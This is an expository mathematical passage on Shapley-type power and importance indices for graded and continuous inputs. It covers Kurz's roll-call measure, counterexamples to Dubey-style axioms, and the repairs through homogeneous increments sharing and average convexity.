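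The Choquet extension is also common in multicriteria decision analysis, where the agents are criteria such as price or comfort and the output is an overall score. Here $v$ can be any monotone TU game with $v(N) = 1$, and $v(S)$ is the weight of the criteria in $S$ taken together. Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui (2019), in *On importance indices in multicriteria decision making*, credit Toshiaki Murofushi with first proposing, in 1992, the Shapley value as the importance of a criterion in such models. The average-effect calculation supports this choice.

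An importance index leaves out much about a function. Marichal and colleagues point out that the minimum, the maximum and the arithmetic mean are extremely different, but every agent has the same importance in all three. Telling them apart requires further indices that measure how the inputs interact.

### Functions that are not monotone

Everything so far assumes that raising an input never lowers the output. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017) drop this assumption in *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games* and argue that efficiency then no longer makes sense.

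The motivating example is how comfortable people find the air in a room, given its temperature, humidity and speed. Comfort rises with temperature up to about 23°C and then falls, and humidity and air speed also have a best level somewhere in the middle. The earlier extensions of the Shapley value to graded inputs all require the attributes' values to sum to $v(\text{top})$, the output when every attribute is at its highest level. If the function is monotone, $v(\text{top})$ is the score of the best possible option, and an attribute's importance can be its share of that score. In the comfort example, $v(\text{top})$ is the score of the hottest, dampest and windiest air, which may be close to 0. The attributes are not dividing up that score, so there is no reason for their values to sum to it.

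Suppose three attributes have levels 0, 1 and 2, and satisfaction is 1 at (2, 1, 1) and 0 everywhere else. Raising attribute 1 can increase satisfaction but never lower it. Raising attribute 2 or 3 from 0 to 1 can also increase satisfaction, but raising it again to 2 undoes the gain, so the net effect of each is 0. An index of net effects should therefore give attribute 1 a positive value and the others 0. The sum of these values is positive, which conflicts with efficiency because efficiency requires the sum to be $v(2, 2, 2) = 0$.

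Their alternative index is easiest to describe with cells, each consisting of two neighbouring levels of every attribute. Within a cell, each attribute is at its lower or upper level, so subtracting the function's value at the lowest corner gives a TU game. The *signed index* of an attribute is the sum of its Shapley values over all cells. The indices of all attributes add up to the sum, over the cells, of the function's change from the lowest corner to the highest. An axiom requiring this total replaces efficiency. When each attribute has only two levels, there is one cell and the axiom is ordinary efficiency.

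In the three-attribute example, the signed index is (1, 0, 0), so attributes 2 and 3 score the same as null agents even though satisfaction depends on getting both of them right. Grabisch and colleagues therefore added an *absolute index* in 2019, which applies the same weights to the size of each one-step change and gives (1, 1, 1). The two indices are equal for monotone functions. For continuous functions, the signed index corresponds to the average of the slope $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which is Kurz's unnormalised $\psi$, and the absolute index corresponds to the average of $|\partial f / \partial x_i|$.

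They test both on a model of thermal discomfort with three levels each of humidity (0, 50 and 100%), temperature (23, 25 and 28°C) and air speed (0, 0.2 and 1 metre per second). The last row of the table shows an efficient alternative, which applies the Shapley formula only to the eight combinations of extreme levels.

| Index | Humidity | Temperature | Air speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 188.17 | 17.67 | 247.17 | 453 |
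| Absolute | 188.17 | 50.33 | 248.50 | 487 |
| Shapley formula on the extremes | 31.17 | −3.83 | 53.67 | 81 |

The signed and absolute indices are sums over eight cells, so we can compare their proportions with the last row, but not their sizes. Discomfort never falls as humidity rises, so humidity has the same value in the first two rows. Rising temperature sometimes increases discomfort and sometimes reduces it, so temperature's absolute index is nearly three times its signed index. Its efficient index is slightly negative because that index ignores the intermediate levels, where rising temperature mostly increases discomfort. The low importance of temperature may be surprising, but the model covers only 23 to 28°C, and a wider interval could easily change the result.

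The argument against efficiency is convincing if the total must be $v(\text{top})$, but it does not rule out every fixed total. Kurz's original roll-call definition, which counts the outputs still possible, does not require the function to be monotone. The number of possible outputs always falls to one by the end, so the credits have a fixed total even in the comfort example. When satisfaction is 1 only at (2, 1, 1) and all levels are equally likely, each attribute gets 1/3, in the same proportions as under the absolute index. The attributes share the uncertainty about the output, which is positive even if the top-level score is 0.

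Without monotonicity, though, the roll-call model depends on the probabilities even in yes–no voting. Suppose a proposal passes if agent 1 and exactly one of agents 2 and 3 say yes. If each agent says yes with probability $p$, agent 1's value is $2(1-p^2)/3$. This is 1/2 when $p = 1/2$ but falls towards 0 as $p$ approaches 1, because agents 2 and 3 then usually both say yes and defeat the proposal however agent 1 votes.

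## Finding the extra axiom that graded and continuous rules need

In *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013), Kurz introduced the roll-call measure $\Phi$ and conjectured that Dubey's theorem carries over to continuous inputs, so that only $\Phi$ satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null property and transfer. In 2019 Kurz and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a few simple indices that also satisfy all four axioms, and which show what a correct theorem has to add.

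### Rivals that satisfy all four axioms

The roll-call measure averages each agent's credit over all orders and all lists of inputs. But the credits in an order add up to 1 for every list of inputs, so efficiency doesn't depend on averaging over the lists. Suppose every agent always announces the same input $a$, and we average only over the orders. Call the resulting index $\Phi^a$.

The formula is efficient because the credits still telescope. A null agent never changes the range of possible outputs, so it gets 0. Two interchangeable agents get equal values because they announce the same input, and every order can be paired with one in which they swap places. Transfer holds because the formula is linear in $f$.

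Take $f = x_1 x_2^2$. If agent 1 is called first, the range shrinks from 1 to $a$ and then to 0. If agent 2 is called first, it shrinks from 1 to $a^2$ and then to 0. Hence

$$\Phi^a(f) = \Big( \frac{1 - a + a^2}{2},\; \frac{1 + a - a^2}{2} \Big).$$

This agrees with $\Phi(f)$ only when $a(1-a) = 1/6$, so $a$ is about 0.21 or 0.79, and neither value works for $x_1 x_2^3$.

Another rival changes the outputs instead of the inputs. It squares the function and then applies the roll-call measure, giving $\Phi(f^2)$. Squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers, so the square of a maximum is the maximum of the squares, and likewise for minima. The rival therefore satisfies transfer because $\Phi$ does. It also satisfies the other three axioms, since $f^2$ has the same null and interchangeable agents as $f$ and still runs from 0 to 1. For $x_1 x_2^2$, the square is $x_1^2 x_2^4$. Its average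 range is 1/3 after agent 1 has spoken and 1/5 after agent 2 has, so agent 1 gets $(2/3 + 1/5)/2 = 13/30$.

| Index | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\Phi$ | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| $\Phi^a$ with $a = 1/2$ | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| $\Phi^a$ with $a = 0$ or $a = 1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $\Phi(f^2)$ | 13/30 | 17/30 |

Both constructions have many variants. Any probability distribution over lists of inputs that treats the agents alike gives an index with all four properties, even if the inputs are correlated. We can also replace the square with any continuous increasing function that fixes 0 and 1. So the four axioms leave open how likely different inputs are and how much a given change in the output should count.

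### Where Dubey's induction breaks

The problem already appears with two outputs. Let $u_{(a_1, \dots, a_n)}$ be the rule under which a proposal passes exactly when every agent $i$ chooses at least level $a_i$. These rules take the place of unanimity games. Every rule with two outputs is the maximum of such rules, and the minimum of two such rules is another, with the higher of the two levels for each agent. Transfer therefore still reduces every rule with two outputs to these by Dubey's induction, as Kurz showed in 2016.

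The gap is at the start of the induction. Symmetry gives equal shares only to interchangeable agents, such as the members of a unanimity game, so it places no condition on the shares of two agents who have to reach different levels.

The smallest example has two agents who can vote no (0), abstain (1) or vote yes (2). Under $u_{(1,2)}$, a proposal passes if agent 1 doesn't vote no and agent 2 votes yes. By efficiency, the agents' values are $(x, 1-x)$, but the other axioms don't determine $x$. The maximum and the minimum of $u_{(1,2)}$ and $u_{(2,1)}$ both treat the agents alike, so by transfer each agent's values under the two rules add up to 1, and $u_{(2,1)}$ has the values $(1-x, x)$. In every other rule of this kind, either one agent is null or the two are interchangeable.

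There are 18 rules with two agents, three input levels and two outputs, and the agents' values depend on $x$ in eight of them. For example, if a proposal passes when agent 2 votes yes or when neither agent votes no, agent 1's value is $1/2 - x$. An index without negative values must therefore have $x$ between 0 and 1/2.

In the previous section, the roll-call model gave agent 1 a value of $(1-m)/2$ in $u_{(1,2)}$ if each agent abstains with probability $m$. As $m$ goes from 0 to 1, this value takes every $x$ from 1/2 down to 0. In this small case, choosing a nonnegative index that satisfies Dubey's axioms is the same as choosing how often agents abstain. If the three options are equally likely, the values are (1/3, 2/3). If everyone always abstains, the values are (0, 1), because abstaining is enough from agent 1 but not from agent 2, so agent 2 settles the vote in either order.

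With more agents and levels, the four axioms leave more numbers undetermined. In an example by Kurz, three agents choose from four levels, and agents 1, 2 and 3 have to reach at least the second, third and fourth level respectively. The roll-call measure with equally likely levels gives (5/32, 10/32, 17/32), but the axioms don't single out these shares.

Kurz and colleagues (2019) nevertheless remark that efficiency, symmetry, the null property and transfer are sufficient when there are only two outputs, citing a 2005 theorem by Josep Freixas. This is wrong for the axioms as they define them, since $u_{(1,2)}$ has two outputs. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2020), in *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index*, use the same example to show that a rival exists for any number of outputs when there are at least three input levels. A correct theorem for two outputs therefore needs a further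 axiom or a stronger version of one of the four.

### Homogeneous increments sharing

The 2019 repair carries over the idea of making one more coalition win. In a graded rule there is no sharp line between winning and losing, so Kurz and colleagues work with a coalition's *potential influence*, which is how far its members could move the output together if everyone else's input were fixed:

$$\Delta_f(S, x_{-S}) = f(1_S, x_{-S}) - f(0_S, x_{-S}).$$

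Here $1_S$ and $0_S$ mean that all members of $S$ choose 1 or all choose 0. Suppose we change $f$ into $g$ in such a way that the potential influence of one coalition $S$ rises by $\varepsilon$ whenever the outsiders' inputs lie in a certain box $D$, and no other potential influence changes. *Homogeneous increments sharing* requires

$$p_i(g) - p_i(f) = \begin{cases} \lambda_S \cdot \varepsilon \cdot \text{vol}(D) & \text{if } i \in S, \\ -\gamma_S \cdot \varepsilon \cdot \text{vol}(D) & \text{if } i \notin S, \end{cases}$$

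where $\lambda_S$ and $\gamma_S$ may depend on $S$ but not on $f$, $g$, $\varepsilon$ or $D$.

The axiom treats all members alike and all outsiders alike, as symmetric gain–loss does, and makes the effect of a change independent of the starting rule, as transfer does. The factors $\varepsilon$ and $\text{vol}(D)$ are new. Including $\text{vol}(D)$ excludes $\Phi^{1/2}$, under which a change matters only if $D$ contains the point where all outsiders choose 1/2, regardless of the size of $D$. Including $\varepsilon$ excludes measures that square the function first, since they count a rise in the output from 0.8 to 0.9 more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

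A second axiom extends the result from step functions to others. If a sequence of step functions on finer and finer grids converges uniformly to $f$, their values must converge to the value of $f$. The theorem is that, for three or more agents, $\Phi$ is the only index that satisfies

- efficiency,
- the null property,
- homogeneous increments sharing, and
- the limit axiom

on the monotone functions that step functions can approximate in this way, which include all the continuous ones.

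With three agents we can derive symmetry, so it is not on the list. Each simple game defines a function that outputs 1 if the agents whose inputs are exactly 1 form a winning coalition, and 0 otherwise. Let $q_1, q_2, q_3$ be the unknown values for three-agent unanimity.

1. If {1, 2} starts to win, agent 3 becomes null and loses $q_3$. By efficiency, agents 1 and 2 gain $q_3/2$ each. If {1, 3} starts to win, agent 2 loses $q_2$ and the other two gain $q_2/2$ each.
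2. After both changes, agent 2 has $q_3/2$ and agent 3 has $q_2/2$.
3. If {1} now starts to win as well, agent 1 is a dictator and the others drop to 0. Both are outsiders, so they lose the same amount, and $q_2 = q_3$.

The same argument with agent 2 in the role of agent 1 shows that all three values are 1/3. With only two agents, there is no second outsider to compare, so the theorem needs symmetry as an extra axiom.

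The same kind of argument, going from large coalitions to small ones, shows that $\lambda_S$ and $\gamma_S$ are the amounts we found earlier for yes–no voting. When $S$ starts to win, a member's Shapley–Shubik index rises by $\lambda_S$ and an outsider's falls by $\gamma_S$.

The rest of the proof builds up a step function by raising the output on one box of inputs at a time. Each such step can change the potential influence of several coalitions. Suppose we divide each of three agents' scales in half, and raise the output from 0 to 1 where agents 1 and 3 are in the upper half and agent 2 is in the lower half. The box has four relevant faces on the edge of the cube:

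| Face | Potential influence | Volume of $D$ | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = x_3 = 1$ | {1, 3} gains 1 | 1/2 | +1/12 | −1/6 | +1/12 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | {1} gains 1 | 1/4 | +1/12 | −1/24 | −1/24 |
| $x_3 = 1$ | {3} gains 1 | 1/4 | −1/24 | −1/24 | +1/12 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | {2} loses 1 | 1/4 | +1/24 | −1/12 | +1/24 |
| **Total** | | | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/6 |

The totals equal the changes that occur when {1, 3} becomes a winning coalition in a simple game, as they should, because halving the scales turns the rule into a yes–no vote.

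### Average convexity

The 2020 repair starts from a simpler formula for $\Phi$. For each coalition $S$, let

$$\hat f(S) = \int_{[0,1]^n} \big( f(1_S, x_{-S}) - f(0_S, x_{-S}) \big)\, dx.$$

This is the average range of outputs that remain possible when only the members of $S$ have yet to speak. It defines a TU game, which Kurz and colleagues call the *average game* of $f$, and $\Phi(f)$ is the Shapley value of this game. This is because, in a roll call read backwards, the agents join the coalition of those who have not yet spoken one by one, in random order, and each agent's average credit is the amount it adds to $\hat f$.

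For $x_1 x_2^2$, the average game gives agent 1 a worth of 1/3 alone, agent 2 a worth of 1/2 alone, and the pair a worth of 1. The pair's worth exceeds the sum of the individual worths by 1/6, and each agent gets half of this surplus, so the values are 5/12 and 7/12. The individual worths are Kurz's average-effect measure $\psi$, so both measures come from the same game. For graded inputs, a sum over lists of inputs replaces the integral.

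*Average convexity* concerns mixtures of average games, where a mixture is a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Whenever

$$\sum_t \alpha_t \hat f_t = \sum_t \beta_t \hat g_t$$

for two such mixtures, the axiom requires

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\, p(f_t) = \sum_t \beta_t\, p(g_t).$$

In particular, two functions with the same average game must have the same values. By the theorem, $\Phi$ is the only index that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null property and average convexity. The theorem holds for $(j,k)$ simple games with any numbers of levels and for monotone functions on $[0,1]^n$, and needs no limit axiom or minimum number of agents.

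The axiom determines the free number in $u_{(1,2)}$. The average game of this rule has worths 1/3 for agent 1, 2/3 for agent 2 and 1 for both. If agent 1 is a dictator, meaning that only a yes from agent 1 counts, the worths are 1, 0 and 1. If agent 2 is the dictator, they are 0, 1 and 1. Mixing the two dictator rules with weights 1/3 and 2/3 gives the average game of $u_{(1,2)}$. Efficiency and the null property give a dictator 1 and the other agent 0, so $u_{(1,2)}$ must have the values (1/3, 2/3).

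The general proof follows Shapley's. For every coalition $S$ we need a function in which the members of $S$ are interchangeable and all other agents are null, so that the first three axioms give each member $1/|S|$. If the average games of these functions span all TU games, any $\hat f$ is a linear combination of these games. We move the negative terms to the other side, divide both sides by their total weight, and apply average convexity to the two mixtures.

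For continuous inputs, Kurz and colleagues use functions that output 1 if every member of $S$ chooses exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. These are not continuous, so the published proof doesn't cover someone who admits only continuous functions. But the theorem is still true for that class, because the products $\prod_{i \in S} x_i^2$ serve the same purpose. For example, $x_1 x_2^2$ has the same average game as

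$$\tfrac{1}{6} x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3} x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} x_1^2 x_2^2.$$

In this mixture, the average range with only agent 1 outstanding is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and with only agent 2 outstanding it is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as required. The values are therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\big) = \big(\tfrac{5}{12}, \tfrac{7}{12}\big).$$

The squares are necessary because the plain product $x_1 x_2$ has the same average game as $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, so it adds nothing to the functions $x_1$ and $x_2$.

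### Why ordinary convexity is too weak

Ordinary convexity requires that $p(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha\, p(f) + \beta\, p(g)$ for nonnegative weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to 1. It looks similar but applies only when one function is itself a mixture of others.

Convexity does exclude the alternative that squares first. The function $(x_1 + x_1 x_2)/2$ is the average of $x_1$, which has values (1, 0), and $x_1 x_2$, which has values (1/2, 1/2), so convexity requires its values to be (3/4, 1/4). Squaring first gives (2/3, 1/3) instead.

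It also links rules with three outputs to rules with two, since each three-output rule is the average of the rules "does the output reach 1?" and "does the output reach 2?", with pass and fail scored as 2 and 0. The three-level example in the previous section, where agent 1 had a value of 5/12, splits this way. The first rule passes if agent 1 votes yes or agent 2 at least abstains, and it gives agent 1 a value of $x$. The second passes if either agent votes yes, and it gives agent 1 a value of 1/2. Agent 1's value in the original rule is therefore $(x + 1/2)/2$, which is 5/12 for $x = 1/3$.

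But convexity can't determine $x$. A positively weighted mixture of two pass–fail rules is itself a pass–fail rule only if the two rules are identical, so convexity places no condition on rules with two outputs. The indices $\Phi^a$ are linear in $f$, so they satisfy convexity on every class.

Average convexity applies more often because very different functions can have the same average game. Kurz and colleagues give the example of a rule that passes a proposal only if everyone chooses the top level and a rule that passes it unless everyone chooses the bottom level. The mixture of dictatorships above also differs from $u_{(1,2)}$. If agent 1 abstains and agent 2 votes yes, $u_{(1,2)}$ passes the proposal, while the mixture outputs 2/3.

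### How much the new axioms assume

Average convexity is tailored to the index. It requires the index to depend only on a function's average game, and the definition of that game already assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is the point in dispute. If we fix every input at some $a$ below the top level instead of averaging, and restate the axiom for the resulting game, the same proof characterises $\Phi^a$. Each of these rival indices therefore has its own characterisation, as does every index once we allow an axiom like Dubey and Shapley's on the Banzhaf total.

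Kurz and colleagues motivate average convexity by describing $\hat f(S)$ as the expected strength of the coalition $S$. That description is reasonable, but someone who accepts it can apply Shapley's original axioms directly to the average game and doesn't need the extra axiom.

Homogeneous increments sharing has more independent appeal, because one can ask whether the members of a strengthened coalition should gain equally without having any index in mind. However, $\text{vol}(D)$ is the probability that the outsiders' inputs fall in $D$ if all inputs are equally likely. If we replace it with another probability, still drawing inputs independently from one common distribution, the same argument leads to the roll-call measure for that distribution. Kurz and colleagues call the axiom quite strong.

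The assumption of equally likely inputs is harder to defend for graded rules than for yes–no rules, where the Shapley–Shubik index doesn't depend on it. *The Public Good index for games with several levels of approval* (Kurz, 2021) describes conference reviewers who grade a paper on a seven-level scale from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Reviewers may well avoid the ends of such a scale.

The result also depends on how finely the ballot divides the options. Suppose we split "abstain" in $u_{(1,2)}$ into "lean no" and "lean yes", and that either is enough from agent 1 and neither is enough from agent 2. The conditions for passing are the same in substance, but with four equally likely levels agent 1's value falls from 1/3 to 1/4. A designer who knows roughly how often agents choose each level would do better to put those frequencies into the roll-call model. The resulting index still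 satisfies Dubey's four axioms if the frequencies are the same for every agent, but it depends on those frequencies as well as on the rule.

Kurz and colleagues point out another oddity. The index uses the function only where at least one agent is at an extreme, because the roll-call model sets missing inputs to the top or bottom level. With three agents, four input levels and four outputs, the output for the inputs (1, 2, 1) can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 without directly affecting the index, as long as the rule stays monotone. This is hard to accept for a committee whose members usually take moderate positions. Dubey's axioms don't require the index to ignore such outputs. With two agents, four input levels and two outputs, the axioms leave three numbers free, one for each pair of different nonzero levels, and most choices of these numbers make the index depend on the outputs for moderate inputs.

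### Banzhaf and Public Good versions

The second conjecture in the 2013 paper is that symmetry, the null property, transfer and the appropriate total determine the average-effect measure $\psi$. The rivals also refute this conjecture, because the index $\psi + \Phi - \Phi^a$ satisfies all four conditions. Its total equals that of $\psi$ because $\Phi$ and $\Phi^a$ have the same total. For $x_1 x_2^2$ with $a = 1/2$, this index is (3/8, 11/24) and $\psi$ is (1/3, 1/2), both of which add up to 5/6.

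Average convexity also repairs this conjecture. The measure $\psi_i(f)$ is the worth of agent $i$ alone in the average game, so $\psi$ satisfies the axiom. The proof above then works with the new total in place of efficiency. The result has the weaknesses of both axioms, since the total already contains the index.

According to Kurz and colleagues, Freixas characterised a Banzhaf index for $(j,k)$ simple games in 2005, and in 2019 Giulia Bernardi and Freixas characterised two power indices for (3,2) simple games, which allow abstention. Any list of axioms that characterises such an index must determine the shares in $u_{(1,2)}$. With three equally likely options, $\psi$ also gives (1/3, 2/3) there, and symmetry still doesn't determine these shares.

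A later characterisation does not compare the agents. The *Public Good index* of an agent in a simple game is the number of minimal winning coalitions to which it belongs, and normalising it gives Holler's index. Kurz extends the Public Good index to $(j,k)$ simple games by replacing minimal winning coalitions with lists of inputs for which lowering any positive input would lower the output. An agent's value is the sum of the outputs over all such lists in which its input is positive.

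In an example with three agents and three levels, the output is 2 if $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ reaches its maximum of 12, 1 if it is at least 7 but below 12, and 0 otherwise. The relevant lists are (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0), each with output 1, and (2, 2, 2), with output 2, so the values are (6, 5, 4). Kurz also considers a version that counts only how much the output drops if the agent lowers its input by one level. Each agent then gets 1 instead of 2 for the last list, so the values are (5, 4, 3). The two versions coincide when there are only two outputs, a case Courtin and Tchantcho had already characterised in 2020.

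The characterisation of the first version has two axioms. One fixes the agents' total at the sum just described. The other requires a *potential*, which is a number $P(v)$ for every rule $v$ such that

$$p_i(v) = P(v) - P(v_{-i}),$$

where $v_{-i}$ is the rule for the remaining agents when agent $i$'s input stays at 0. For this purpose, the class must include rules that always output 0, since a proposal may have no chance without agent $i$. If $\Lambda(v)$ is the required total, adding up the equations for all agents gives

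$$P(v) = \frac{1}{n} \Big( \Lambda(v) + \sum_{i \in N} P(v_{-i}) \Big).$$

Starting from $P = 0$ when there are no agents, this determines the potential of every rule, and therefore every value. No step requires two agents to be interchangeable, so the argument works even if agents need different levels.

If the same method instead requires the values to add up to the highest output, scaled to 1 when that output is the top level, the recursion again gives exactly one index, the rival $\Phi^a$ with $a = 0$ rather than the Shapley–Shubik index. In $u_{(1,2)}$, the proposal fails if either agent's input stays at 0, so both smaller rules have a potential of 0 and each agent gets 1/2 instead of (1/3, 2/3). Setting a departing agent's input to 0 has the same effect as assuming that everyone votes no.
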